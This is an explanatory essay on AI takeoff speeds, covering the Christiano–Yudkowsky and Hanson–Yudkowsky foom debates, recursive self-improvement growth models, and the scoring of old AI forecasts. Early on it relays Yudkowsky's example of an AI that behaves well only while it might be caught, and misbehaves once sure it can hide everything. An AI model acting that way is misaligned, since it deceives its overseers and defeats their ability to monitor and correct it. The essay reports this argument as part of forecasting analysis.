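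Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world produces. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. In a fast takeoff, growth would jump from roughly today's rate to an enormous one without spending years in between. Neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling has happened yet. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the dispute.

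Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage reply to the essay and a conversation between the two. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come first but denied that they would have nearly as much effect. Fermi's reactor, for example, produced hardly any power an hour before it succeeded, even though it was almost able to sustain a reaction. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower than the Flyer. An AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing might behave perfectly because its operators would otherwise catch it, while one sure of hiding everything could misbehave.

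He also doubted that world output was a good measure of AI progress. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy caused most of the delay in using it. He expected similar obstacles to keep AI from having much effect on output until it was powerful enough to get around them. Output could stay close to its old trend while AI became far more capable, so Christiano's test measures AI's effect on the economy better than it measures AI's abilities.

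Christiano responded to these examples in a further discussion that year with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who also works on AI forecasting. He said the Wright Flyer had to get much better before aeroplanes mattered, and by then a whole industry was improving them. He thought nuclear weapons were about as sudden as an important technology could plausibly be, and even they had taken years and tens of billions of dollars. He accepted that DeepMind's AlphaZero had probably put computer Go about ten years ahead of its earlier trend, but said few people had been trying hard to improve Go programs. He expected such jumps to become rarer as more money went into a technology.

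### Apes and two-hour fooms

Human evolution was harder for Christiano to explain. Yudkowsky again pointed to chimpanzees, which he thought had at least 95% of our brain's machinery but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano answered that natural selection had never favored animals for being good at technology, whereas AI developers want their systems to be useful and so should build many useful ones along the way. Yudkowsky replied that adding fairly few genes had still turned an ape's mind into one that could master nuclear physics, so some small changes in design must bring very large gains in general ability.

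This shows that such a jump is possible, but AI developers might reach the same abilities by a smoother route. Yudkowsky granted that the method used to train neural networks takes a somewhat smoother route than evolution did.

By the later discussion, the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky had narrowed to timing. Christiano thought it obvious that an AI able to foom in two hours would come after one able to do it in two years, and Yudkowsky agreed. They disagreed about whether the slower AI would come more than two years earlier, and so have time to finish. Christiano's rough guess was that the time needed to foom might halve each year. Going from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, so on that guess the slower AI would come about thirteen years earlier.

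Even two years would be extremely fast by historical standards. An economy that doubled every month, the slow end of Hanson's forecast, would grow about four thousandfold in a year. He expected output to be doubling annually within three years of the first clear sign if the change came as gradually, by his measure, as the Industrial Revolution had. That leaves barely enough time for the four-year doubling in Christiano's test.

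In a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. *davidson on takeoff speeds*, a blog post about the model, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

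## What must be true of the numbers for self-improvement to run away?

How sharply an AI's abilities would rise depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this using analogies with reactors, tools and cities. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated it as a question about rates of return. If an AI, or a population of AIs, spends a certain amount of thought on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, how much extra thinking does it gain? He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and considered it the key unknown.

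Yudkowsky described three possibilities, using the multiplication factor k from Fermi's reactor as a metaphor. If k is below one, improvement fizzles out. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so an AI that invests work w might get back only about log w. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only a little more than one. If k is slightly above one, economic growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the world's mental work, a view he tentatively attributed to Hanson. If k is well above one, the result is foom.

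Yudkowsky found that increasing inputs produced different rates of progress in different historical cases. Chess programs made only steady gains in rating as their computing power grew exponentially. Intel's research effort also grew exponentially, but the power of its chips grew even faster. He concluded that no single law covered all such cases, and that forecasters should model the causes behind each curve.

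Yudkowsky also gave a deliberately naive extrapolation. Computing speed doubled about every eighteen months while researchers' brains ran at a constant speed. If the researchers ran on the computers, the first doubling would take eighteen months, the next nine, the one after that four and a half, and so on. These times add up to thirty-six months, by which point speed would be infinite. He didn't trust the figure, but he thought it hinted at something important, because researchers who think faster should get results sooner.

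The calculation leaves out his own observation about Intel. Intel's researchers thought at a constant speed, but the company kept paying for more of their time. If each doubling takes more research than the last, researchers who think twice as fast will need more than half the time the last one took to finish the next. A forecast therefore has to compare how fast the research effort grows with how fast the problems get harder.

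*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives his formula for how fast a system's intelligence changes. The rate of change equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. At first, people supply the effort. Past a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so the effort rises with the system's intelligence.

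If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Growth is faster than exponential only if recalcitrance falls or effort rises more than in proportion to intelligence. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, one member of the reading group complained that Bostrom had given no idea of how much the effort would grow or where the crossover lay. Those numbers would be hard to supply because intelligence has no agreed unit.

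### A model from economics

Economists already had a similar equation with quantities that they could try to measure. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI, it usually means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same ability takes half as much compute. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises.
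- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by about a quarter each time A doubles.

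If the number of researchers is fixed and β is positive, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones suggested that it had kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed increasing research effort to sustain steady progress.

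AI changes this by supplying the labour. If AIs do all the research, then L = CA, where C is the compute that runs them. Chips that can run 1,000 AI researchers today can run 2,000 once efficiency has doubled, so better technology produces more researchers without anyone buying another chip. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant k (not Fermi's k), so dA/dt = kA^p, where the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before if p is below 1, the same time if p equals 1, and less time if p is above 1. In the last case, efficiency in the model reaches infinity at a finite date.

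Because p = 1 + λ − β, it is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Many papers write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, or the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 1.5, doubling the research doubles efficiency one and a half times. The AI workforce then more than doubles, so the next round has more labour than is needed to keep up the pace. If r is 0.75, the workforce less than doubles, and progress slows.

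Papers use the letter r for both quantities. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent p. If r is λ/β, then p = 1 + β(r − 1), so the two are always on the same side of 1 but usually differ. If β is 0.4, a returns ratio of 1.2 means an exponent of only 1.08. Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that some papers write the threshold as a fraction and others as a sum. They also show that the threshold changes if research needs experimental compute that extra labour can't replace.

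### A worked example

Suppose compute is fixed, AI does all the research, λ is 0.6, and efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. The table shows efficiency, as a multiple of its starting value, for three values of β.

| Time | β = 0.8 (p = 0.8, r = 0.75) | β = 0.6 (p = 1, r = 1) | β = 0.4 (p = 1.2, r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 years | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
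| 3 years | 13 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 years | 23 | 81 | About 38,000 |

For any p other than 1, the solution is A = [1 − (p − 1)kt]^(−1/(p − 1)), with A starting at 1 and t in years. If A initially grows at a rate of threefold a year, k is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. When p is 1.2, the bracket starts at 1 and shrinks by about 0.22 a year. After three years the bracket is 0.341, and raising that to the power −5 gives an A of 217. After about 4.6 years the bracket reaches zero and A becomes infinite. The first doubling takes about seven months and each later one takes 87% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into those 4.6 years.

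The three cases look much alike for the first year, when growth of 2.7, 3 or 3.5 times would be hard to tell apart with existing rough measures of AI progress. By the fourth year, the highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. An early measurement of the growth rate therefore gives little evidence of which path AI is on.

The example also bears on Yudkowsky's claim that a closed loop must either fizzle or explode. In this model, as he argued, growth is exactly exponential only if p is exactly 1. But values near 1 give almost the same result for years. With p at 0.98, efficiency is 24 times higher after three years. With p at 1.02, it is 30 times higher, and it doesn't become infinite for more than 45 years. Even a "fizzle" with p at 0.8 brings a thirteenfold gain in three years. The threshold is sharp in the long run, but people might hardly notice in the first few years which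 side of it they were on.

The smooth curve also makes the date look more certain than it is. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, replaced it with separate discoveries that arrive at random but more often as the software improves. The threshold stayed at r = 1, but the model now gave a range of dates. In one illustration, the smooth model reached infinity after about 17 months. With random discoveries, the middle 90% of outcomes fell between 15.5 and 17.9 months when each discovery improved the software by 1%, and between about 7 and 57 months when each improved it tenfold. The timing of an explosion would be much harder to predict if progress came from a few big insights rather than many small ones.

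### How long each round takes

So far we have assumed that each gain in efficiency immediately enlarges the workforce. In practice, the researchers must find an improvement, build it into an AI and put that AI to work. The time these steps take is the generation time. A generation time also set the pace of Fermi's reactor, and Ord argues that it determines whether a growth model can reach infinity at all.

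Ord first shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity. The equation dA/dt = kA^p cannot produce such growth, but dA/dt = A log A can. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A equals log A, so log A grows exponentially. A is then squared in each equal period. It might go from 10 to 100, 10,000 and then 100 million, but it is still finite on any date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Smooth equations need a rather special formula to produce such growth. Ord finds that when improvements arrive in separate rounds, faster-than-exponential growth is usually of this kind.

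If each round of self-improvement takes three months, twenty rounds fit into five years, and twenty finite gains, however large, add up to a finite total. To reach infinity by a given date, an AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the length of a round would have to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. If successive rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit. If they take a year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they all fit into two years. Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings fitted into thirty-six months for the same reason.

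By Ord's theorem, a model with separate rounds reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to an unlimited one. The rounds must shorten fast enough however large the gains are, but if they do, adding just 1 to A in each round is enough. Doubling time can't replace generation time, because if every round takes three months but multiplies A by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero and A still never reaches infinity.

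Li and colleagues reach a similar result for a smooth version of the Jones-type model, in which AI labour depends on how efficient AI was some time ago. With any fixed delay, efficiency never becomes infinite in a finite time, whatever the value of r. Suppose improvements in the p = 1.2 example take a year to reach the AI workforce, which stays at its starting size for the first year. After three years, efficiency is about 16 times its starting level, rather than 217 times. After five years it is about 180 times its starting level, whereas without the delay it would already have become infinite. Growth still accelerates, with efficiency rising 2.4-fold in the second year and 3.7-fold in the fifth. Eventually the total number of doublings grows by half every year.

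Yudkowsky's foom requires an overwhelming gain within weeks or hours, but not an infinite one. If a round of self-improvement takes three months, an AI that becomes overwhelmingly capable in a week has to make the whole jump in a single round. Otherwise, it needs a loop that takes hours or minutes and keeps producing large gains. Ord mentions loops that take from seconds to decades, but expects the shortest to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the AI changes.

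Ord thinks it especially likely that generation time will reach a minimum. As AI takes over the research, rounds would get shorter and growth would accelerate. Once rounds could get no shorter, equal percentage gains in each one would produce steady exponential growth, though much faster than before. This growth would later level off. It could still be dangerous. He notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

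### More researchers or better ones

In the step L = CA, making AI more efficient increases the number of AI researchers, but they need not be more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more exactly, a labour explosion. He suggests treating it as a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Some efficiency gains do lead to cleverer systems, because a developer that needs less compute to train a given model can use the same chips to train a better one. Chan and colleagues apply the same equation to this case by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency. They call this assumption "potentially questionable", because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

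Tadepalli (2026) uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, to illustrate the problem with the Jones-type model. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli calls this implausible and divides AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

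An explosion then requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to be above 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves fast enough, a fixed supply of compute has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow enough. Tadepalli's model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task, but it no longer assumes that enough weak researchers can do every task.

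This gap matters more for foom than for a milder explosion. In a milder explosion, companies could get years of progress in months from a vast workforce of AIs no cleverer than good human researchers. But Yudkowsky predicted a mind far more intelligent than anything else on Earth, and he doubted that many small minds could match a large one. The Jones-type model can show how AI research might accelerate, but not that it would produce such a mind.

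### Why the infinity is not a forecast

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this form, with p = 2, to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the original paper gave a margin of about five and a half years either way. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, von Foerster didn't expect the population to become infinite and thought that social, biological or ecological limits would intervene.

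People who use these equations for AI take a similar view. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware has a maximum speed, that researchers must solve some problems in sequence, and that r must fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits. Progress could also stall much earlier, at the limits of available data, silicon chips or neural networks.

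Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time an AI works before making a mistake. It becomes infinite when the AI performs a certain kind of task perfectly, even if it is poor at everything else.

An equation that eventually breaks down can still be useful until then, just as exponential growth describes bacteria well until they run out of food. In the example with p = 1.2, efficiency passes a thousand times its starting value after about three years and five months, more than a year before it becomes infinite. Progress that followed the curve that far and then stopped would still have changed AI enormously. But the equation contains no ceiling, so we can't use it to tell whether progress would get that far.

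## How can forecasts this old be scored fairly?

We can't determine from growth equations whether AI will run away, but Hanson and Yudkowsky also made many simpler forecasts, and people have had eighteen years to check them. Their claims fall into three kinds, which need different evidence to settle. Foom is the conditional claim that if an AI becomes able to do AI theory, its ability will shoot up within weeks or hours. Both men also made incidental forecasts about how AI would reach that point, such as how much computing power it would need and whether developers would share their improvements. Yudkowsky also put dates on some events, mostly in essays he wrote before the debate. He could be right about any of these and wrong about the rest.

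### A condition that may not have been met

The absence of foom so far counts against Yudkowsky only if some AI has already reached the point where he expected it to start. In 2008 he placed that point roughly where an AI could rewrite the standard AI textbook, by which he meant improving the theory in it. Drafting a chapter on request, as current models can, doesn't meet that standard. AI systems now do part of the work of improving the theory alongside people, but he didn't specify in his posts how large a part would be enough.

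An earlier version of the claim is a little easier to test. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied to the philosopher Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would lead straight to something drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving seed AI to get stuck until it understood its own architecture, then make a "sharp snap upwards" that would start below human level and rapidly pass it. He conceded more than once that More could be right, and called his belief that no later bottleneck would follow "just a guess". If an AI did stall at the human level, he thought it would break through within ten years. A seed AI that stayed there longer would prove him wrong, but nobody has built one of the kind he described.

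Events can still weaken the case for foom before anyone meets the condition. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump partly because he thought the first capable AI would need little hardware and a few deep insights, and that its improvements would be hard to trade. If those premises are false, he needs other reasons for the conclusion. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thought one version of foom, in which a small program on modest hardware abruptly multiplies the world's output, was very likely to turn out false. But he still listed it among the predictions not yet known to be wrong.

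Correct incidental forecasts would also be weaker evidence than they seem. In an online exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky described his story as business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end. He said that until then, both of them would forecast by extending the same straight lines. Christiano answered that if they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't point to those years afterwards as support for his view.

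### The 2023 review

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous LessWrong author 1a3orn scored the two men's incidental forecasts from their debate. 1a3orn quoted only from the book of the debate, with page numbers, to avoid picking out each man's best or worst remarks. 1a3orn also compared each man's forecasts with the other's, since a forecast that looks poor alone may still be better than the alternative. Most of the chosen predictions appear more than once in the book, and all are ones on which the following fifteen years had brought strong evidence. 1a3orn worded each so that Yudkowsky affirmed it and Hanson denied it.

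The page numbers proved useful when Yudkowsky later recalled having argued against Hanson that people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument, though Yudkowsky had made some similar ones.

1a3orn scored each item by asking who would have been more surprised by what happened, a reader of Hanson or a reader of Yudkowsky. Statisticians have an exact version of this rule. Suppose an event had a 60% chance on Hanson's view and a 20% chance on Yudkowsky's. If the event happens, the odds favouring Hanson's view over Yudkowsky's triple. If it doesn't, they halve, because that outcome had a 40% chance on Hanson's view and an 80% chance on Yudkowsky's. The debate contains few probabilities and 1a3orn didn't supply any, so the size of each surprise is a matter of judgement.

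Hanson came out a little ahead, winning three of the five items that 1a3orn considered fairly clear. He won on the importance of computing power, the sharing of what an AI has learned, and the sharing of improvements to its design. Yudkowsky won on the database project Cyc and on AI arriving before brain emulations. 1a3orn found two more items, the value of human knowledge and whether simple designs would generalise, too unclear to award. 1a3orn thought the result could reasonably range from about even to a large win for Hanson, depending on how a reader weighs the topics.

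The narrow version of that verdict is easier to defend, because the five items aren't independent. 1a3orn noted that the two forecasts about sharing mirror each other, and attributed Hanson's success on both partly to developers settling on similar neural network designs. If each forecast would triple the odds in Hanson's favour on its own, the two together would multiply them by nine if they were unrelated, but only by three if the second was bound to follow from the first. Counting them as one leaves the two men level at two each. Hanson's lead would then depend on how the items are weighted, and 1a3orn did think that computing power mattered more than Cyc. The point about emulations was minor, since both men had been very unsure when either technology would arrive.

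1a3orn also acknowledged that the sample was small, and that they had skimmed parts of the book that seemed irrelevant, such as those on the origin of life, and so might have missed an important statement. Using one document also excludes everything the two men wrote elsewhere. The scores date from 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest evidence about general AI. Developers have since relied much more on models that learn from their own attempts at problems, which could change the answer on human knowledge in particular.

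The rule also compares the two men only with each other, so Hanson can beat Yudkowsky without having foreseen much. Garfinkel, too, thought that Hanson's side fitted later progress better, but he pointed out that Hanson clearly hadn't been imagining anything like modern neural networks.

1a3orn also concluded more broadly that Hanson had been wise to rely on ideas with a record of successful prediction. Hanson had used economic theory to predict that AI designs would converge and improvements would spread, while Yudkowsky had reasoned from human evolution and been wrong about computing power. This gives Hanson's method some support, but the evidence comes from the same few items as the score, and Hanson still favoured Cyc despite using that method.

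### Rival claims of victory

Yudkowsky has said that events have fit his view better than Hanson's. In 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games, he wrote that events looked "a heck of a lot more like the Yudkowskian" hypothesis than the Hansonian one. Hanson replied that this was very slight evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without human knowledge.

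Two careful people could both claim that the same history supported them, which might mean that neither had made a real forecast. One reader of 1a3orn's review distinguished forecasters from astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that people will later read as correct predictions. The reader suggested that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still seriously dispute it after its time has passed.

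The item on sharing what AIs have learned shows why this objection has some merit. 1a3orn called Hanson the clear winner because engineers routinely build new systems from parts of trained ones. Other readers scored the item for Yudkowsky because developers still train most large models from scratch and can't easily combine what two finished language models have learned. Both observations were accurate, but the debaters had never specified whether "sharing" meant engineers reusing a network or two AIs exchanging what they had learned, or how much sharing would count.

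People can keep disagreeing about a forecast even if it had real content, because the losing side usually has a reason to keep arguing. A defender of Cyc, for example, could still point out that the company behind it has customers. A better test is whether a neutral person could have said beforehand what would count as a miss. Christiano's 2018 criterion clearly meets this standard, because anyone can check from figures for world output whether the slow doubling came before the fast one. Most of the 2008 forecasts meet it only partly, because they give a direction, such as more computing power or less, but not an amount.

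Tournament forecasters can be scored fairly because they assign probabilities to many precisely worded questions. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky left a record of such forecasts, so Yudkowsky's claim to have won is hard to verify, and a critic's list of his mistakes isn't a scored record either.

### The dates Yudkowsky gave

Yudkowsky's early writing contains forecasts with dates that can be checked. In January 2001, Jim Fehlinger, a mailing-list reader, remarked that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had moved from 2035, as far as Fehlinger remembered, to 2025 and then to 2008. In his reply, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) didn't dispute this. He said the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 was now "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that Fehlinger could rely on it.

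The table lists Yudkowsky's main dated forecasts. The figures from 1999–2000 come from *The Plan to Singularity*, where he called them his best guesses. Garfinkel quotes Yudkowsky's forecast of nanotechnology by 2010 and the one about his institute's AI.

| Written | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| By 1999 | Molecular nanotechnology | "No later than 2010" |
| 1999–2000 | Molecular nanotechnology | 95% chance between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, which he then moved to 2010 or earlier |
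| 1999–2000 | AI | 2020 |
| 1999–2000 | Uploading a human mind | 2040 |
| 2001 | His institute's AI surpasses humans | Between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 |
| 2001 | The Singularity | By 2020, and safely by 2025 |

Apart from uploading, which he forecast for 2040, these forecasts failed. The worst miss was nanotechnology, which he gave at least a 95% chance of arriving by 2020. He also guessed 2020 for an AI that would bring about the Singularity. That guess looks better, because language models able to discuss almost any subject followed within a few years, though they are not the kind of AI he had in mind. He expected nanotechnology to arrive about ten years before AI, but AI has advanced far more.

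*The Plan to Singularity* assumes for each of its dates that progress continues at its current pace and that none of the other listed technologies arrives first. A defender could therefore blame a missed date on slower nanotechnology research, but Yudkowsky planned his own work around these dates. He also projected that without intervention the world would end in a war fought with nanotechnological weapons, which remains untested because those weapons have not been developed.

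In his reply to Fehlinger, he also explained why his predicted date for the Singularity was now so much earlier. He believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand, reasoning that the brain needs so many neurons only because each one is slow. Nanotechnology had advanced faster than he expected, and cognitive science and commercial AI had too, to a lesser extent. He had also stopped wondering whether he would ever collect a state pension and started asking what he needed to do before the Singularity came.

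### What a young man's mistakes are worth

On his website, Yudkowsky describes everything he produced in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". It would be unfair to quote the dates he forecast back then as his current opinion, but they are still part of his record. Garfinkel added that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early errors, he mostly explained why he had taken so long to worry about dangerous AI. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky hadn't examined why his forecasts had failed.

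Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made most of these forecasts, and some readers compared them to a bad school essay. In later reflections on his post, Garfinkel rejected the comparison. He argued that few people of that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then start an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. Garfinkel also saw the same taste for dramatic and confident predictions in Yudkowsky's 2022 writing about AI.

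Garfinkel admitted that he had gone looking for bad predictions and used the first examples that came to mind, which clearly weakens his evidence. He said that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. One critic replied that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that people should take Yudkowsky's ideas very seriously while allowing for overconfidence in his probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but saw that as a separate question from how far to trust his estimates.

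The early dates are almost no evidence about whether the argument for foom is sound, since its premises are true or false whoever states them. Counting six rows also makes the dates look worse than they are, because several depend on the same assumptions and so amount to one or two large mistakes. Older people made similar mistakes. Good, for example, thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not by 2000. Yudkowsky had become more cautious about dates by the time of the debate book, writing of machine intelligence, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either".

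Yudkowsky's early mistakes deserve more weight where the reasoning behind them survived. In both 2001 and 2008, he thought that the brain's slow neurons made it a misleading guide to how much computing power a mind needs. He had also already made one confident forecast based on the belief that a small team with modest hardware could suddenly succeed, and it failed. That is a reason to demand better evidence for the belief the second time, and to be especially wary of "weeks or hours", though the mistakes of a twenty-year-old are much weaker evidence than what has happened in AI since.

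## Was AI built from new ideas, or from computing power and human text?

Yudkowsky believed that a mind needs little hardware, that a few deep insights separated the AI of his day from human ability, and that a well-designed AI could manage without most of what people had learned over the centuries. Hanson expected AI to need plenty of computing power, many small improvements and a large stock of human knowledge. We can test these beliefs against large language models, because we know roughly what went into them.

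### A mind on a desktop computer

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had predicted the hardware almost exactly but had overestimated how much of it a mind needs. He therefore guessed that a mind about as formidable as a human's could run on "a modern-day desktop computer, or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He thought the brain was wasteful because its neurons were slow and its design was not very clever, and that something "substantially smaller" would probably be enough if a superintelligence did the design.

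The guess that a human-level mind could fit on a 2008 desktop was about running a finished mind, which takes far less computing than training one, so the amount of computing used in today's training runs can't refute it. Somebody may still write such a program. But if it is possible, a version ten thousand times less efficient would have fitted on the largest supercomputer of 2008, and nobody found that version.

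Progress came from using far more hardware. The present era of AI usually dates from 2012 and AlexNet, a neural network that identified objects in photographs. 1a3orn notes in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* that AlexNet's makers ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network than usual in a week. The compute used to train machine-learning models then doubled about every six months until 2020, a 65,000-fold increase in eight years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), compute for the leading language models has since grown fivefold a year, or about 10,000-fold in total. Multiplied together, these figures give an increase of several hundred million times since AlexNet, though they cover different kinds of model.

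The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations. A good desktop computer from 2008 could do perhaps fifty billion calculations a second, so it would have needed more than 300 million years to do as many.

Spending has grown too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that five companies expect to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026. Amazon plans to spend the most, $220 billion, followed by Alphabet (up to $205 billion), Microsoft (about $170 billion), Meta (up to $145 billion) and xAI's owner, SpaceX (up to $88 billion). By comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year. Training accounts for only part of the companies' total, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the most advanced models.

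Hanson wrote less about hardware, but in 2011 he remarked that AI usually succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people "implement old methods more vigorously". Much of the next decade fits this description. In 2019, for example, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game *Dota 2*. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) credits the victory mainly to running existing methods on thousands of graphics chips for months. OpenAI Five's network was 20 times larger than AlphaGo's, the program that had beaten a Go champion three years earlier, and OpenAI trained it for 25 times as long.

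However, developers got most of the growth in training compute by spending more, and only a small part from falling prices. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the compute used has risen fivefold.

Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this. In 2013 he listed three ways a takeoff might start, and the last was that somebody with money might throw "an unprecedented amount of computing power" at algorithms that could make some use of it. But he still expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware". The 2010s would have greatly surprised someone who relied on his main forecast, and 1a3orn was right to score this item for Hanson.

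### What better algorithms were worth

Algorithms have also improved greatly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that these improvements cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Cheaper chips explain some of that fall, but small models can also now do what only much larger ones could before. One reader of 1a3orn's review thought this might count strongly in Yudkowsky's favor.

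The early language models used far more compute than they needed to, but the algorithmic gain of 2.5-fold a year is still smaller than the fivefold annual growth in compute. If we count every doubling equally, algorithms supplied a little over a third of the combined improvement. An earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues for 2012 to 2023 gives a similar share, with a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms and a roughly ten-millionfold gain from compute.

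Dividing the credit in this way assumes that an algorithm is worth the same on any computer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including a better basic design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, they could account for a total gain of less than a hundredfold.

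The team then compared two designs, the LSTM and the transformer, at several sizes. The LSTM, a kind of network from the 1990s, reads text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, now underlies nearly all language models. It relates each word directly to the earlier ones and can process a whole passage at once during training, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations side by side. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

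The gap was widening, so Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the budgets typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, counting each doubling equally |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
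| All together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, so a small error in the trend would change the 352 a lot. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate, though better data or many small improvements might explain the difference. But the most important result here, that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, was observed directly in the experiments.

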